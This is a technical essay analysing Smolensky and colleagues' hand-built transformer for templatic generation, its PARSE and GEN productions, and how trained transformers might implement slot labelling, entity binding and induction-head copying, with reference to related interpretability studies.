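PSL also lets a program repeat layers and pass a position's full state to the next position. These features make programs easier to write, but RASP and ordinary transformers have neither. In these respects, a network from Tracr is closer to what training might produce.

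### The perfect scores and what they prove

Smolensky and colleagues ran the DAT on the first 1,000 prompts from each of four test sets, and it got every prompt right. One set had familiar sizes, and the other three were the out-of-distribution sets, with seven-symbol slots, seven slots and new symbols respectively. The trained transformers did far worse on those three. The DAT also completed nine hand-written prompts, including one that required turning an active sentence into a passive one and another that required dividing fractions.

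A correct program should get perfect scores. Its rules compare symbols without using their identity, apart from a few reserved markers, so a capital pair is no harder than a lower-case one. The rules also don't refer to a fourth or seventh slot. The tests mainly confirm that the program and its compilers have no serious bugs.

The DAT is therefore proof that a network built from query-key matching can fill such templates without MLPs, and at sizes where trained networks fail. It doesn't show that training would produce such weights, because people wrote all of them. The proof also doesn't directly cover a standard transformer, because the DAT modifies the architecture in several ways.

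Smolensky and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, that PSL is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform. Five productions are enough for each instruction of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. But this result has a similar limit, because the proof repeats the layers that carry out these productions for as long as the computation needs. A network with six layers, each used once per symbol, can't do that.

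### How the DAT differs from the trained transformers

The most obvious mismatch is in the number of productions. In its list of hypotheses about trained models, the 2024 version of the paper gives the number as 29. Elsewhere it gives 24 for analysing the prompt and seven for generating the answer, which matches its tables and makes 31. The paper doesn't explain the lower figure. The DAT has one layer per production, so it has 31 layers, while the trained GPT-style models have six. Smolensky and colleagues accept that a trained network would not use a whole layer for each production.

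The DAT's actual depth is greater than 31, because four pairs of layers repeat until nothing changes. Each pair spreads a label to the right, one position per pass. In Swap, the label for the example's region starts at position 1 and has to reach position 12, which takes at least 11 passes, or 22 layer steps. Longer prompts need more passes. A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spread labels this way over long distances.

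One rule also requires attention to later positions. It marks a symbol in the example's question as a delimiter if the symbol appears again in the cue's question, so in Swap, the V at position 4 has to attend to the V at position 16. A GPT-style model can't attend to later positions, so it would have to record this information at position 16 or later. The encoder of a standard encoder-decoder transformer can attend in both directions, but that model scored below both GPT-style models on the two structural tests, so the ability to attend forward evidently wasn't decisive.

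The DAT also differs from a GPT-style model in what each new position inherits during generation. After the DAT writes a symbol, the next position starts with the complete final state of the previous one, except for the position number. Once it has written J in Swap, the network therefore already has a record that J belongs to slot y. In a GPT-style model, the next position starts with only the embedding of J and information about its position. It can attend to earlier positions, but each layer can use only what the layers below it computed there, so no layer can read labels computed in the top layer. The model could recover these labels by finding J in the cue's question, where it occurs just once, but that would require an extra layer.

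Passing on the full state would also make training slower or more complicated. Transformers normally train on all positions of a known answer at once. If each position needed the final state of the one before, the model would have to process them in order.

The remaining mismatch is the DAT's hard attention, which selects exactly one position or none, whereas an ordinary head always distributes a total weight of 1. Suppose a query tests four variables, one position matches all four, and 30 others match three. If each additional match multiplies a position's weight by 148 (about $e^5$), the correct position gets 83 percent of the attention. With 60 near misses, it gets 71 percent. A sound rule could therefore become unreliable on longer prompts. Larger weights in the query and key matrices would reduce the problem, but training on short prompts might do little to produce them.

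### What a six-layer version would have to merge

The 31 productions differ in how much they need attention. Sorting them by the position that each one reads gives three groups:

| What the production reads | Number | What an ordinary transformer could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the position that it updates | 13 | An MLP, or information in the symbol's embedding |
| The position immediately before | 8 | A head that attends one position back |
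| A position that it finds by its contents | 10 | A head that matches contents |

The only reason the 13 productions in the top row use attention is that the DAT has no other way to change a vector. Repeated layers are also avoidable in principle. A head could attend directly to the most recent marker that starts a region and copy the region label in one step, instead of passing it along one position at a time.

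Different productions can also share a head. A query depends on the contents of its position, so the same weights can make a delimiter attend to one kind of content and a slot symbol to another. Models with several heads per layer could run independent productions in parallel, but the trained models had only one head per layer, which limits each position to one attention pattern at a time.

Theoretical work on a related problem suggests a minimum depth. Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, studied transformers without MLPs on recognising patterns of repeated symbols. For example, AAB and CCD have the same pattern, but ABB has a different one. They proved that one attention layer can't solve the task for all strings, however many heads it has. Roughly speaking, with one layer the final position can compare itself with each earlier symbol, but it can't compare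 two earlier symbols with each other. Two layers with one head each are enough. The first works out the pattern and the second maps it to its label.

Chen and Zou's hardest task is closer to templatic generation. The prompt shows several strings, each followed by an answer symbol, and ends with a string of new symbols that has the same pattern as one of the earlier strings. The network must give the answer that followed that earlier string. Chen and Zou constructed a three-layer solution whose layers find the patterns, attach each answer to its string, and match the final string to the earlier one with the same pattern. In their experiments, trained networks with one or two layers did no better than guessing, while networks with three layers solved the task and those with four learned it faster. They didn't prove that two layers are insufficient.

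Templatic generation is probably harder than Chen and Zou's task, in which patterns have a fixed length, each place holds one symbol, and the answer is a single label or symbol. Their three-layer solution also uses twice as many heads as the pattern has symbols, or eight for a pattern of four. Three layers are therefore a reasonable guess at a minimum, but six layers with one head each may be barely enough.

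The dependencies among the productions suggest the same thing. The program must locate the regions before it can identify the delimiters, and it needs the delimiters to name the slots. It then spreads each name to every symbol in its slot. Starting a new slot in the answer takes two more lookups, one to find which slot comes next and one to fetch its first symbol. That makes six sequential steps, not counting any that look at the previous position.

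A trained network is therefore unlikely to contain the whole program, but it could use a shorter version. For example, it might not need separate names for slots. In Swap, slot x is whatever follows Q in the question and slot y is whatever follows V, so the delimiter in front of a slot could serve as its name. Smolensky and colleagues trained GPT-style models with six layers only. Training the same model with two, three, four and five layers would show how much of the sequence it needs.

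## Finding the slots and marking which symbols belong to them

Before the hand-built network can write an answer, it must identify where each slot begins and ends, and which slots in the cue and the example correspond. Smolensky and colleagues call the productions that do this PARSE, and those that then write the answer GEN. PARSE leaves the symbols unchanged and adds labels to each position. The most important labels are the region, the field, and the type, which records whether the field is a slot or a delimiter.

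### PARSE on the Swap prompt

The Swap prompt has 20 symbols. The example, `Q B C V D E A D E V B C`, fills positions 1 to 12, and the cue, `Q F G V J K L A`, fills positions 13 to 20. At the start, no position has a region or a type, and each position's field label is its position number, so the first B, C and V start in fields 2, 3 and 4.

PARSE marks the regions first. It labels position 1 as the start of the example's question. The same symbol occurs again at position 13, so the cue's question starts there. The first label spreads right to position 12, and the second spreads right to the end of the prompt. The `A` in each half then separates the question from the answer, which makes positions 7 to 12 the example's answer and position 20 the cue's answer. `Q` and `A` receive reserved field labels.

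Next, PARSE marks any other symbol that occurs in both questions as a delimiter. V occurs at positions 4 and 16, so PARSE marks it in both places, and position 16 copies the field label 4 from position 4. The V in the example's answer, at position 10, gets the same type and label.

PARSE then matches the remaining symbols in the example's answer with those in its question. The D at position 8 copies label 5 from the D at position 5. Likewise, E gets label 6, B gets 2 and C gets 3, and all four become slot symbols. A symbol in the answer with no match in the question must be a delimiter that the answer adds, though Swap has no such delimiters. Every symbol that still has no type must be part of a slot.

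At this stage each label still belongs to a single symbol, and nothing connects the cue's slots to the example's. F has label 14 and J has label 17. The delimiters supply the connection. F comes straight after `Q` in the cue, and B comes straight after `Q` in the example's question, so F takes B's label, 2. J comes straight after V, as D does in the example, so J takes D's label, 5. If f* is the field label of the preceding position, the central part of this production is

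$$\text{if } f^*[n] = f^*[N], \text{ then } f[N] := f[n].$$

In this production, n must be a slot symbol in the example's question, N must be a slot symbol in the cue's question, and both must directly follow a delimiter. These requirements make its condition the longest in the program. Smolensky and colleagues regard the production as the core of the network's ability to copy a whole slot.

Only the first symbol of each slot now has the right label. A pair of layers is then applied repeatedly, and in each pass every slot symbol copies the label of the slot symbol directly to its left. C changes from 3 to 2 because it follows B. K takes label 5 from J, and L takes it from K one pass later. Finally, PARSE marks a symbol as the first in its field if its label differs from the previous symbol's. It also switches the network from analysing the prompt to writing the answer.

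| Region | Positions | Symbols | Field label at each position | First in their fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, question | 1–6 | `Q B C V D E` | Q, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 | Q, B, V, D |
| Example, answer | 7–12 | `A D E V B C` | A, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 | A, D, V, B |
| Cue, question | 13–19 | `Q F G V J K L` | Q, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Q, F, V, J |
| Cue, answer | 20 | `A` | A | A |

Field 2 is slot x, field 5 is slot y and field 4 is the delimiter V. The numbers are only names, because every rule that uses them checks whether two labels are equal, not which is larger. Exchanging 2 and 5 throughout the table would therefore not change the answer.

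### When a repeated symbol is not a delimiter

The step that finds delimiters can fail on inputs that the task's rules allow. The rules say that a slot's contents must change between the example and the cue, but two different strings can still share a symbol. Suppose the example's question is `Q B C V D E`, as before, and the cue's question is `Q F G V B K`. Both slots have changed and no symbol occurs twice in a region, so the correct Swap answer is `B K V F G`. But B occurs in both questions, so PARSE would mark it as a delimiter and the network would get the answer wrong.

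If each question contained 16 different letter pairs drawn at random from the 676 possible, about a third of prompts would have at least one pair in both questions. The hand-built network got all 1,000 standard prompts right, so the dataset presumably avoids these overlaps.

A trained transformer may not need to compare the questions. Because the dataset uses letter pairs only in slots and special characters only as delimiters, the network could learn to store each symbol's type in its embedding and recognise a delimiter from the token alone. This shortcut would work on every ordinary prompt in the dataset but fail on prompts that used letter pairs both in slots and as delimiters. High accuracy on the standard test is therefore no evidence that a trained network finds delimiters the way PARSE does.

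### Finding delimiters without looking ahead

If a delimiter looks like any other symbol, as V does in Swap, a network that reads from left to right can't identify it at position 4. The example's answer doesn't help, because it repeats all five symbols (B, C, V, D and E). The first evidence comes at position 16, where V reappears in the cue without the other four.

This is why the production that labels position 4 has to use information from position 16. Smolensky and colleagues describe it as the only production that uses information from a later position, but in their full program the V at position 10 also takes its label from position 16. That production would be easy to change, because position 10 could copy the label from position 4 instead. The production for position 4 is harder to replace, because the information it needs doesn't exist until later in the prompt.

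A GPT-style model could leave position 4 unlabelled and compute the labels at later positions. At position 16, an attention head can attend back to V in the example's question, and the model can record that V is a delimiter. At position 17, the model can then record that J follows the delimiter V. K and L can attend to the most recent delimiter and be labelled the same way. Every slot in the cue's question would then have a label, without any position attending to a later one.

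The example's answer needs a different solution because the model reads it before it can identify the delimiters. The model could provisionally label each symbol in the answer with the symbol that comes before its match in the example's question.

| Symbol in the example's answer | Provisional label | Does the labelling symbol occur in the cue's question? |
|---|---|---|
| D | after V | Yes |
| E | after D | No |
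| V | after C | No |
| B | after Q | Yes |
| C | after B | No |

The model can work out all five labels by looking backwards. When it reaches position 20 and has to start the answer, it can read "after V" from D and search the cue's question for the symbol after V, which is J. It can't use the labels on E, V and C in this way, because D, C and B don't occur in the cue's question. In effect, the cue shows which provisional labels mark the start of a slot. This method requires reading the previous symbol and finding an earlier copy of the current one, two lookups that transformers can easily perform.

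### Binding identifiers in language models

Smolensky and colleagues did not test whether the transformers they trained label slots internally. The closest evidence comes from research on entity binding, a model's ability to keep track of which things in a text belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it in two model families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. In their main task, the model reads one sentence placing Alice in the capital of France and another placing Bob in the capital of Thailand. It must then name the city Bob lives in.

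Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches an identifier to each pair. Alice and France would both carry the identifier for pair 0, and Bob and Thailand would both carry the identifier for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's identifier. In its simplest form, the proposal says that the model adds a vector for the identifier to the vector for the word:

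$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here e is a person, a is a country and k is the pair's number. The sum resembles the state of a position in the hand-built network, where one part holds the symbol and another holds its field.

To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the internal vectors at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. Averaging removes the effect of particular countries and leaves an estimate of the difference between the two identifiers. Adding this difference to the vectors at the first country and subtracting it from those at the second should make the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Editing the vectors at the two names in the same way should have the same effect. The table gives the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scored against the original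 pairs.

| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With only two possible answers, accuracy near zero means that the model consistently chose the other person's country. The double exchange is the experiment's best check that the edits didn't simply damage the model, because two damaging edits should have done more harm than one, but these two cancelled out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

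The identifiers also worked across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original identifiers with ones estimated from the same task or a different one. Accuracy was 88 percent with identifiers from the same task, 87 percent with identifiers from a version that listed all the people before any of the countries, and 71 percent with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31 percent, about the level of guessing. Transfer was weakest, at 47 percent, from a task whose answers were several tokens long. Slots in templates are usually several tokens long too, so the identifiers may not work as well there.

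Smolensky and colleagues see these identifiers as direct counterparts of their own region labels, because the parts of each fact in the prompt share a label. The identifiers also resemble field labels, which apply to a slot whatever its contents. But an identifier for "pair 1" might be an arbitrary name or might mean "second in the list", and prompts with two or three pairs give little basis for deciding which. Feng and Steinhardt showed that the identifiers are more than token positions. When they altered the position information so that the two people or the two countries effectively swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed.

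Feng and Steinhardt also found that many weighted combinations of identifier vectors work as identifiers, provided they are far enough apart. When two identifiers were close together, the model's accuracy fell to around 50 percent, which is chance. Mistakes should therefore become more common if long lists crowd the identifiers together. They also identified one question-answering task in which the model does not use this mechanism and instead binds an attribute directly to its entity.

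### Longer lists and three ways to retrieve an item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of three to 20 groups. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on two binding tasks, and tested two of these models on eight more. Their experiments separate three ways in which a model could retrieve an item:

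- by position, for example from the second group
- by the item's partner, which they call lexical retrieval
- by a pointer to the item itself, which they call reflexive retrieval.

In an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts and moved part of its internal state from one run to the other. The prompts list what four people love:

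| Group | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They replaced the residual-stream vector at the last token of the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer, with the corresponding vector from the other prompt. If the vector means "the second group", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

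In lists of 20 groups, the position signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups near the indicated position, so the signal had become imprecise. Its effect in the middle weakened steadily as the lists grew. The other two signals, the partner and the pointer, each favoured a single item. Models relied mainly on the partner when the question asked for the last item in a group, and mainly on the pointer when it asked for the first.

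Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula for the score of the item in group i:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The formula's three terms represent the position, the partner and the pointer, which indicate groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The position term is a bell curve whose width depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add weight to exactly one group. When fitted to the answers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula scored 0.95 on average for how closely its predicted probabilities matched the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used exact position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

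These results come from an experiment that deliberately makes the signals point to different items, so they don't mean that language models usually retrieve the wrong item from the middle of a list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the position signal point to the same item as the partner or the pointer, the Gemma model consistently gave the correct item. The blurred signal matters for templates because it shows what may happen to a network that has nothing better than position to use.

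The pointer also solves the problem of backward-only attention. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't store "tea" at Tim's position. To answer "Who loves tea?", it stores a pointer to Tim at the position of "tea" and retrieves that pointer when it processes the question. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer that did not occur in the original prompt. Moving the vector at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model give that answer, but moving it one layer later did. A causal model could store information about a delimiter in a similar way, with a link to the V at position 4 stored at V's later occurrence at position 16.

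### Learning to bind from scratch

It's hard to know how binding mechanisms arise in large language models because they learn from so much text. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, instead trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on a single task. Its input was a 17-line program with lines such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`, and it had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. Finding that value took one to four steps through the program, and other assignments were distractions.

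Training had three phases. At first the network learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12 percent of programs right. It then improved abruptly to 56 percent, mainly by answering with the number from the first or second line. This shortcut worked well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Eventually the network learned to follow the assignments and got more than 99.9 percent of new programs right.

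Wu and colleagues traced the general method by changing the number at the start of a chain, running the network again, and copying parts of its internal state from the changed run into the original one. When the answer was not in the first two lines, the network passed the number from one line of the chain to the next through successive layers. One attention head in layer 8 took part in two steps of the chain, so the network had not learned a completely separate mechanism for each step.

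The network also represented variable names and their values separately. At the relevant positions, Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions in the residual stream that carried the number and 26 that carried the variable name. Swapping only the number directions changed the output as predicted in 92.17 percent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08 percent. These directions resemble the separate state variables in the hand-built network, but they were learned through ordinary training.

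The network kept using the first-line shortcut after it had learned the general method. It still moved an answer on line 1 straight to the end of the program, and used the general method when the shortcut would fail. A transformer trained on templates might likewise learn to identify slots by their order ("first slot, second slot") for familiar sizes and add a more general method later. Wu and colleagues' tests don't show how well such a mixture works on larger problems, because their test programs had the same length and the same range of chains as the training programs.

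Their analysis also suggests that the network tracked only the variables it needed to find the answer. PARSE labels every position in the prompt before the answer begins. There is no obvious reason for a trained transformer to do the same, and it might label only the symbols at the start of each slot, or leave out slots that the answer doesn't use.

### What entity binding leaves out

All three studies concern binding between items that are easy to identify. English grammar links "Ann" with "ale", and the layout of a program links `k` with `2`. In templatic generation, the network must first find where each slot begins and ends. A slot may contain several symbols, and the answer may place several slots in a new order, whereas the answer in the binding tasks is usually one short item.

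Templates would also require labels to be used differently. A question about Ann repeats the name "Ann", so the model can use the name to find her partner. In a template, the contents of slot x in the example do not reappear in the cue. A network can match B in the example's question with B in the example's answer, but it can't use B itself to find F in the cue. The delimiters do recur, so they are the closest equivalent to the partner in lexical retrieval. The binding results therefore show that trained transformers can form and use labels of the right general kind, but not that they use such labels for slots.

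### Three ways to label a slot

In Swap, a network could label J K L as "field 5", as "the second slot" or as "the slot after V". Any of these labels would produce the right answer, and each applies to the whole slot however long it is. They lead to different predictions when a template has more slots than any in training.

| Label | What a seven-slot template requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
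| Abstract field label | Seven labels that the network can tell apart | Little change while labels last, then a sharp drop |
| Ordinal number | Numbers for slots 5, 6 and 7, which training never included | Failures on later slots, or confusion between neighbouring slots |
| Neighbouring delimiter | Only delimiters like those in training | Little change, apart from confusion between similar delimiters |

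An abstract label has the advantage of depending on neither the slot's contents nor its place in the order. PARSE can't run out of labels, because it names each slot after a position number. A trained network that had learned only four labels would have no label for a fifth slot. The network also needs a way to transfer the label from the example to the cue. PARSE uses the neighbouring delimiter for this, but a trained network could use the slot's number.

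Ordinal numbers transfer easily because the slots come in the same order in both questions. But the training examples have at most four slots. If the network can extend its numbering only roughly, the results for long lists suggest that errors would be most common in the middle slots and that wrong answers would often contain a neighbouring slot's contents. If it can't extend the numbering at all, it should fail whenever the answer uses slot 5, 6 or 7.

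Using the neighbouring delimiter as a label avoids this problem, because the prompt contains a distinct label for every slot. Adding slots creates more possible matches, so ordinary attention may become less focused, but the labels remain familiar. This scheme depends on the rule that no symbol occurs twice in a region. In a natural template with several identical brackets, "the slot after the bracket" would be ambiguous, and the network would need an ordinal number or more context to tell the slots apart.

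The transformers' scores of 18 to 33 percent on seven-slot templates put some limits on these explanations. Consider a network that can handle slots 1 to 4 perfectly and no others. It can still get a seven-slot prompt right if the answer uses only those four slots. Suppose that answers are equally likely to use any number of slots from one to seven, and that the choice of slots is random. The network's expected score is then

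$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{4}{k}}{\binom{7}{k}} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.14.$$

The encoder-decoder transformer's score of 0.18 is not far above the limited network's, so it could be relying almost entirely on the numbers it learned in training. The attention-only transformer's score of 0.33 is more than twice the limited network's, so on this assumption it must be handling some of the later slots. The limited network's score depends heavily on how the dataset chooses its answers. Only 64 of the 13,699 orderings avoid slots 5 to 7, so if all were equally likely, the network would score about 0.005.

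A prompt that changes the order of the delimiters could separate the ordinal scheme from the delimiter scheme more directly. Suppose the example's question is `Q B V C W D`, with the answer `A C`, and the cue's question is `Q F W G V H`. C is in the second slot and also comes after V. A network that uses ordinal numbers should answer G, the symbol in the cue's second slot. A network that uses neighbouring delimiters should answer H, which comes after V, as would the hand-built network. The prompt breaks the task's rules, so neither answer is officially correct, but a consistent preference would show which label the network relies on when the two conflict.

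## Copying the contents of a slot

Once PARSE has labelled the prompt, GEN writes the answer one symbol at a time. At each step it uses either NextField, which starts a new field, or ContField, which continues the current one. In Swap's answer, `J K L V F G`, NextField supplies J, V and F, while ContField supplies K, L and G.

ContField is the best-supported part of the proposal, because researchers have found a very similar mechanism in many trained transformers. But those transformers also use that mechanism for ordinary copying, without a template. So the transformers' lead over Mamba might come from a general ability to copy, at least when slots get longer.

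### ContField on the Swap prompt

Suppose the network has just written J at position 21. J also appears in the cue's question, at position 17, followed by K, so the network writes K next in the answer. It then finds K at position 18 and copies the symbol after it, L.

Doing this literally would take two lookups per symbol, one to find J and one to read its neighbour. The hand-built network saves a lookup by storing the previous symbol at every position, in a variable called s*. It can then search directly for a position whose previous symbol is J.

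| Position | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | V | J | K | L | A |
| Previous symbol (s*) | G | V | J | K | L |
| First in its field? | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

With N as the receiving position and n as the source, as before, the production is:

- Condition: s*[n] == s[N] and f*[n] == f[N], where n is in the cue's question and is not the first symbol in its field
- Action: s[N] := s[n] and f[N] := f[n]

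After J, only position 18 meets the condition, and after K, only position 19 does. After L, only position 20 has the right previous symbol, but its `A` starts a new field and lies outside the question, so ContField copies nothing. Whenever ContField copies something, it sets a flag that blocks NextField. Here the flag stays off, so NextField writes V.

ContField never copies delimiters, even though a delimiter in the dataset can have two symbols, such as `'?`. PARSE spreads labels only through slots, so each symbol counts as a separate field and NextField writes both.

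The rule does not depend on how much of the slot the network has already copied. The step from the second symbol to the third is the same as the step from the ninth to the tenth, so a network that has learned the rule on short slots should be able to copy long ones.

### An induction head with boundaries

Smolensky and colleagues point out that ContField does what an induction head does. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in 2021, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues studied how they arise. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) summarises the later work as finding that induction heads form during training in transformers with at least two layers, and that as they form, the training loss drops noticeably and in-context learning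 suddenly improves.

The induction head depends on an earlier layer, just as ContField depends on s*. In that layer, a "previous-token head" copies each token's predecessor into the token's own position. The induction head then compares the current token with those copies.

Unlike an unrestricted induction head, ContField copies only from the cue's question and only from the current field. The first restriction makes little difference in the dataset because the grammar does not let the cue's slots share symbols with the slots in the example's question. When the network writes J, the only earlier J is in the cue's question, so an unrestricted induction head would find the same K.

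The field restriction matters at the end of every slot. After L, an unrestricted induction head would copy `A`, but the correct symbol is V. A trained network must have some way to override its induction head at such points, but it doesn't have to use field labels. Slots in the dataset contain only pairs of letters, so the network could treat the slot as finished whenever the head predicts anything else.

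### How two layers learn to copy

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, followed the formation of an induction head in a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. A random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice, with random tokens around both copies, and Song and colleagues measured how well the network predicted the second copy. Their out-of-distribution test used segments of 25 tokens and drew all tokens equally often, whereas some tokens had been much more common than others in training.

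At first the network learned only which tokens were common. This helped on familiar data but not on the out-of-distribution test. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors fell sharply on both. A network with one layer never learned more than which tokens were common.

The weights changed at the same moment. Let $x_N$ be the vector for the current token and $x_{n-1}$ the vector for the token just before position n. If the first head copies each token's predecessor, the second head scores position n by roughly

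$$x_N^\top\, W_{QK} W_{OV}\, x_{n-1}.$$

Here the first head writes the predecessor into position n through the matrix $W_{OV}$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the second head's query and key matrices. If the product of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ is close to λ times the identity matrix, the score is close to $\lambda\, x_N \cdot x_{n-1}$. For vectors of equal length, this is largest when the two tokens are the same, which is ContField's condition s*[n] == s[N].

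Song and colleagues found that the product developed large diagonal entries just as the errors fell. The main directions the first layer wrote to also came to match those the second layer read from. The trained network had learned a shared subspace that serves the same purpose as the register reserved for the previous symbol in the hand-built network.

The experiment supports the idea that matching symbols generalises to longer strings. It is close to the templatic setting, since Smolensky and colleagues' attention-only transformer also had one head per layer. But changing the token frequencies is a much milder test than introducing new symbols, because the network had trained on all 64 tokens.

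Variety in the training data also mattered. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the network did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it could memorise the segments instead. The templatic training set fills its slots at random, so memorising their contents would work much less well.

Large models contain many previous-token heads and induction heads, and Song and colleagues tested whether these also communicate through a shared subspace. They estimated such a subspace from the weights of a model's induction heads, then edited a quarter of all the model's attention heads. Removing the subspace from the computation of these heads' attention patterns made the model much worse at copying. Restricting that computation to the subspace reduced accuracy only slightly, although in most of the models the subspace had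 just a twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions. This is stronger evidence than the timing in the small network because it shows that copying depends on the subspace.

They also removed 50 induction heads from several 2023 and 2024 language models. The models still did well on ordinary prompts that asked them to identify a person in a sentence or categorise an object, but far worse when arbitrary symbols replaced the names or categories. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. So these models seem to depend on induction heads most when the meaning of the words can't help them, which is the situation the templatic task is designed to create.

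### Copying tokens and copying words

A language model may also copy a meaningful phrase in pieces larger than a single token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of induction head in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads attend to the next token and copy it. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word and carry information about the whole word.

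To find the second kind, concept heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts that repeated a random string followed by a name or word of several tokens. They took one head's output from such a prompt and inserted it into a run where the earlier text was unrelated. The head counted as a concept head if this raised the probability of the word's second token, which the model would not need to predict until one step later. Few heads scored highly on both kinds of copying.

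In Llama-2-7b, disabling token heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens but not to translate, while disabling concept heads damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not to copy verbatim. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence. Two other models behaved similarly, but disabling token heads gave less clear results in the fourth, Pythia.

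Token heads are the relevant kind for slots filled with random letter pairs. Feucht and colleagues also tested whether any head carried several random tokens at once. Some heads raised the probability of a later random token, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words. This favours ContField's method of copying one symbol at a time over a mechanism that fetches the contents of an arbitrary slot as a unit.

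A model could use both kinds of copying when the slots contain English words. This might be one reason GPT-4 did better with those slots, though nobody has traced GPT-4's copying heads on this task.

### When a slot repeats a symbol

ContField fails if a slot contains the same symbol twice. Suppose slot x in the cue's question holds B C B D, and the network has just written the first B. It searches for a symbol that follows B, and both C and D qualify. The hand-built network takes the leftmost match, C. It then writes B, which follows C, and selects C again after B, so it repeats `B C` without end.

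Changing which match the rule prefers doesn't help. Taking the rightmost match would produce `B D`, and an ordinary attention head would attend equally to C and D. The correct symbol is C after the first B and D after the second, but ContField's condition is the same both times. On ordinary English words, the rule would turn "the dog near the cat" into "the dog near the dog near the dog" and so on.

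One fix is to match more context. At the second B, the last two symbols are C B, and only D follows that pair. The pairs don't match at the start of the slot, because in Swap, slot x follows Q in the question but V in the answer. There the rule would have to fall back on the single symbol B and take the leftmost match. Longer repetitions need longer contexts. In a slot that holds B C D B C E, for example, both D and E follow B C, so two symbols of context aren't enough to determine which comes next.

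The network could instead keep count. Smolensky and colleagues at first number the symbols in a field 0, 1, 2 and so on, then reduce this to "first" and "not first" because their algorithm needs no more. With the full numbers, ContField's condition could be

$$f[n] = f[N], \qquad d[n] = d[N] + 1,$$

where d is a symbol's number within its field and n is still in the cue's question. This rule ignores the symbols altogether, so repetition can't confuse it.

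Counting would be a poor way for a trained network to handle longer slots, though. Training slots have at most four symbols, so the network would never have seen the numbers 4, 5 and 6 that a seven-symbol slot requires. Matching symbols doesn't require these numbers, so the transformers' fairly good scores on seven-symbol slots fit matching better than a learned count.

The templatic task makes matching especially easy to learn. No symbol may occur twice in a region, so the last symbol alone always identifies the next one, and using a longer context or a count doesn't help a network in training. The test sets also lack repeated symbols, so they can't be used to detect a network that would fail on them. Prompts with B C B D in a slot would be a simple way to test this. A network that matches only the last symbol should loop or skip ahead, while one that counts should copy the slot correctly.

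Training on strings with repetitions produces a different kind of copying. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to copy random strings of letters, and any long string must repeat some of the 26 letters. They tested a trained transformer on strings in which a sequence of letters occurred twice, usually followed by a different letter each time. Accuracy stayed about the same when the repeated sequence had up to four letters and began to fall at five. Much the same would happen with a program that looks up the last five letters and copies whatever followed them earlier.

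Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by such a lookup, with an error no greater than the chance that a string contains a repeated sequence of n symbols. For random strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols, that chance is less than

$$L^2 D^{-n}.$$

For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, the bound is about 0.20 when n is 4 and 0.008 when n is 5. When n is small, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Templates need only n = 1, because the rules remove all repetitions.

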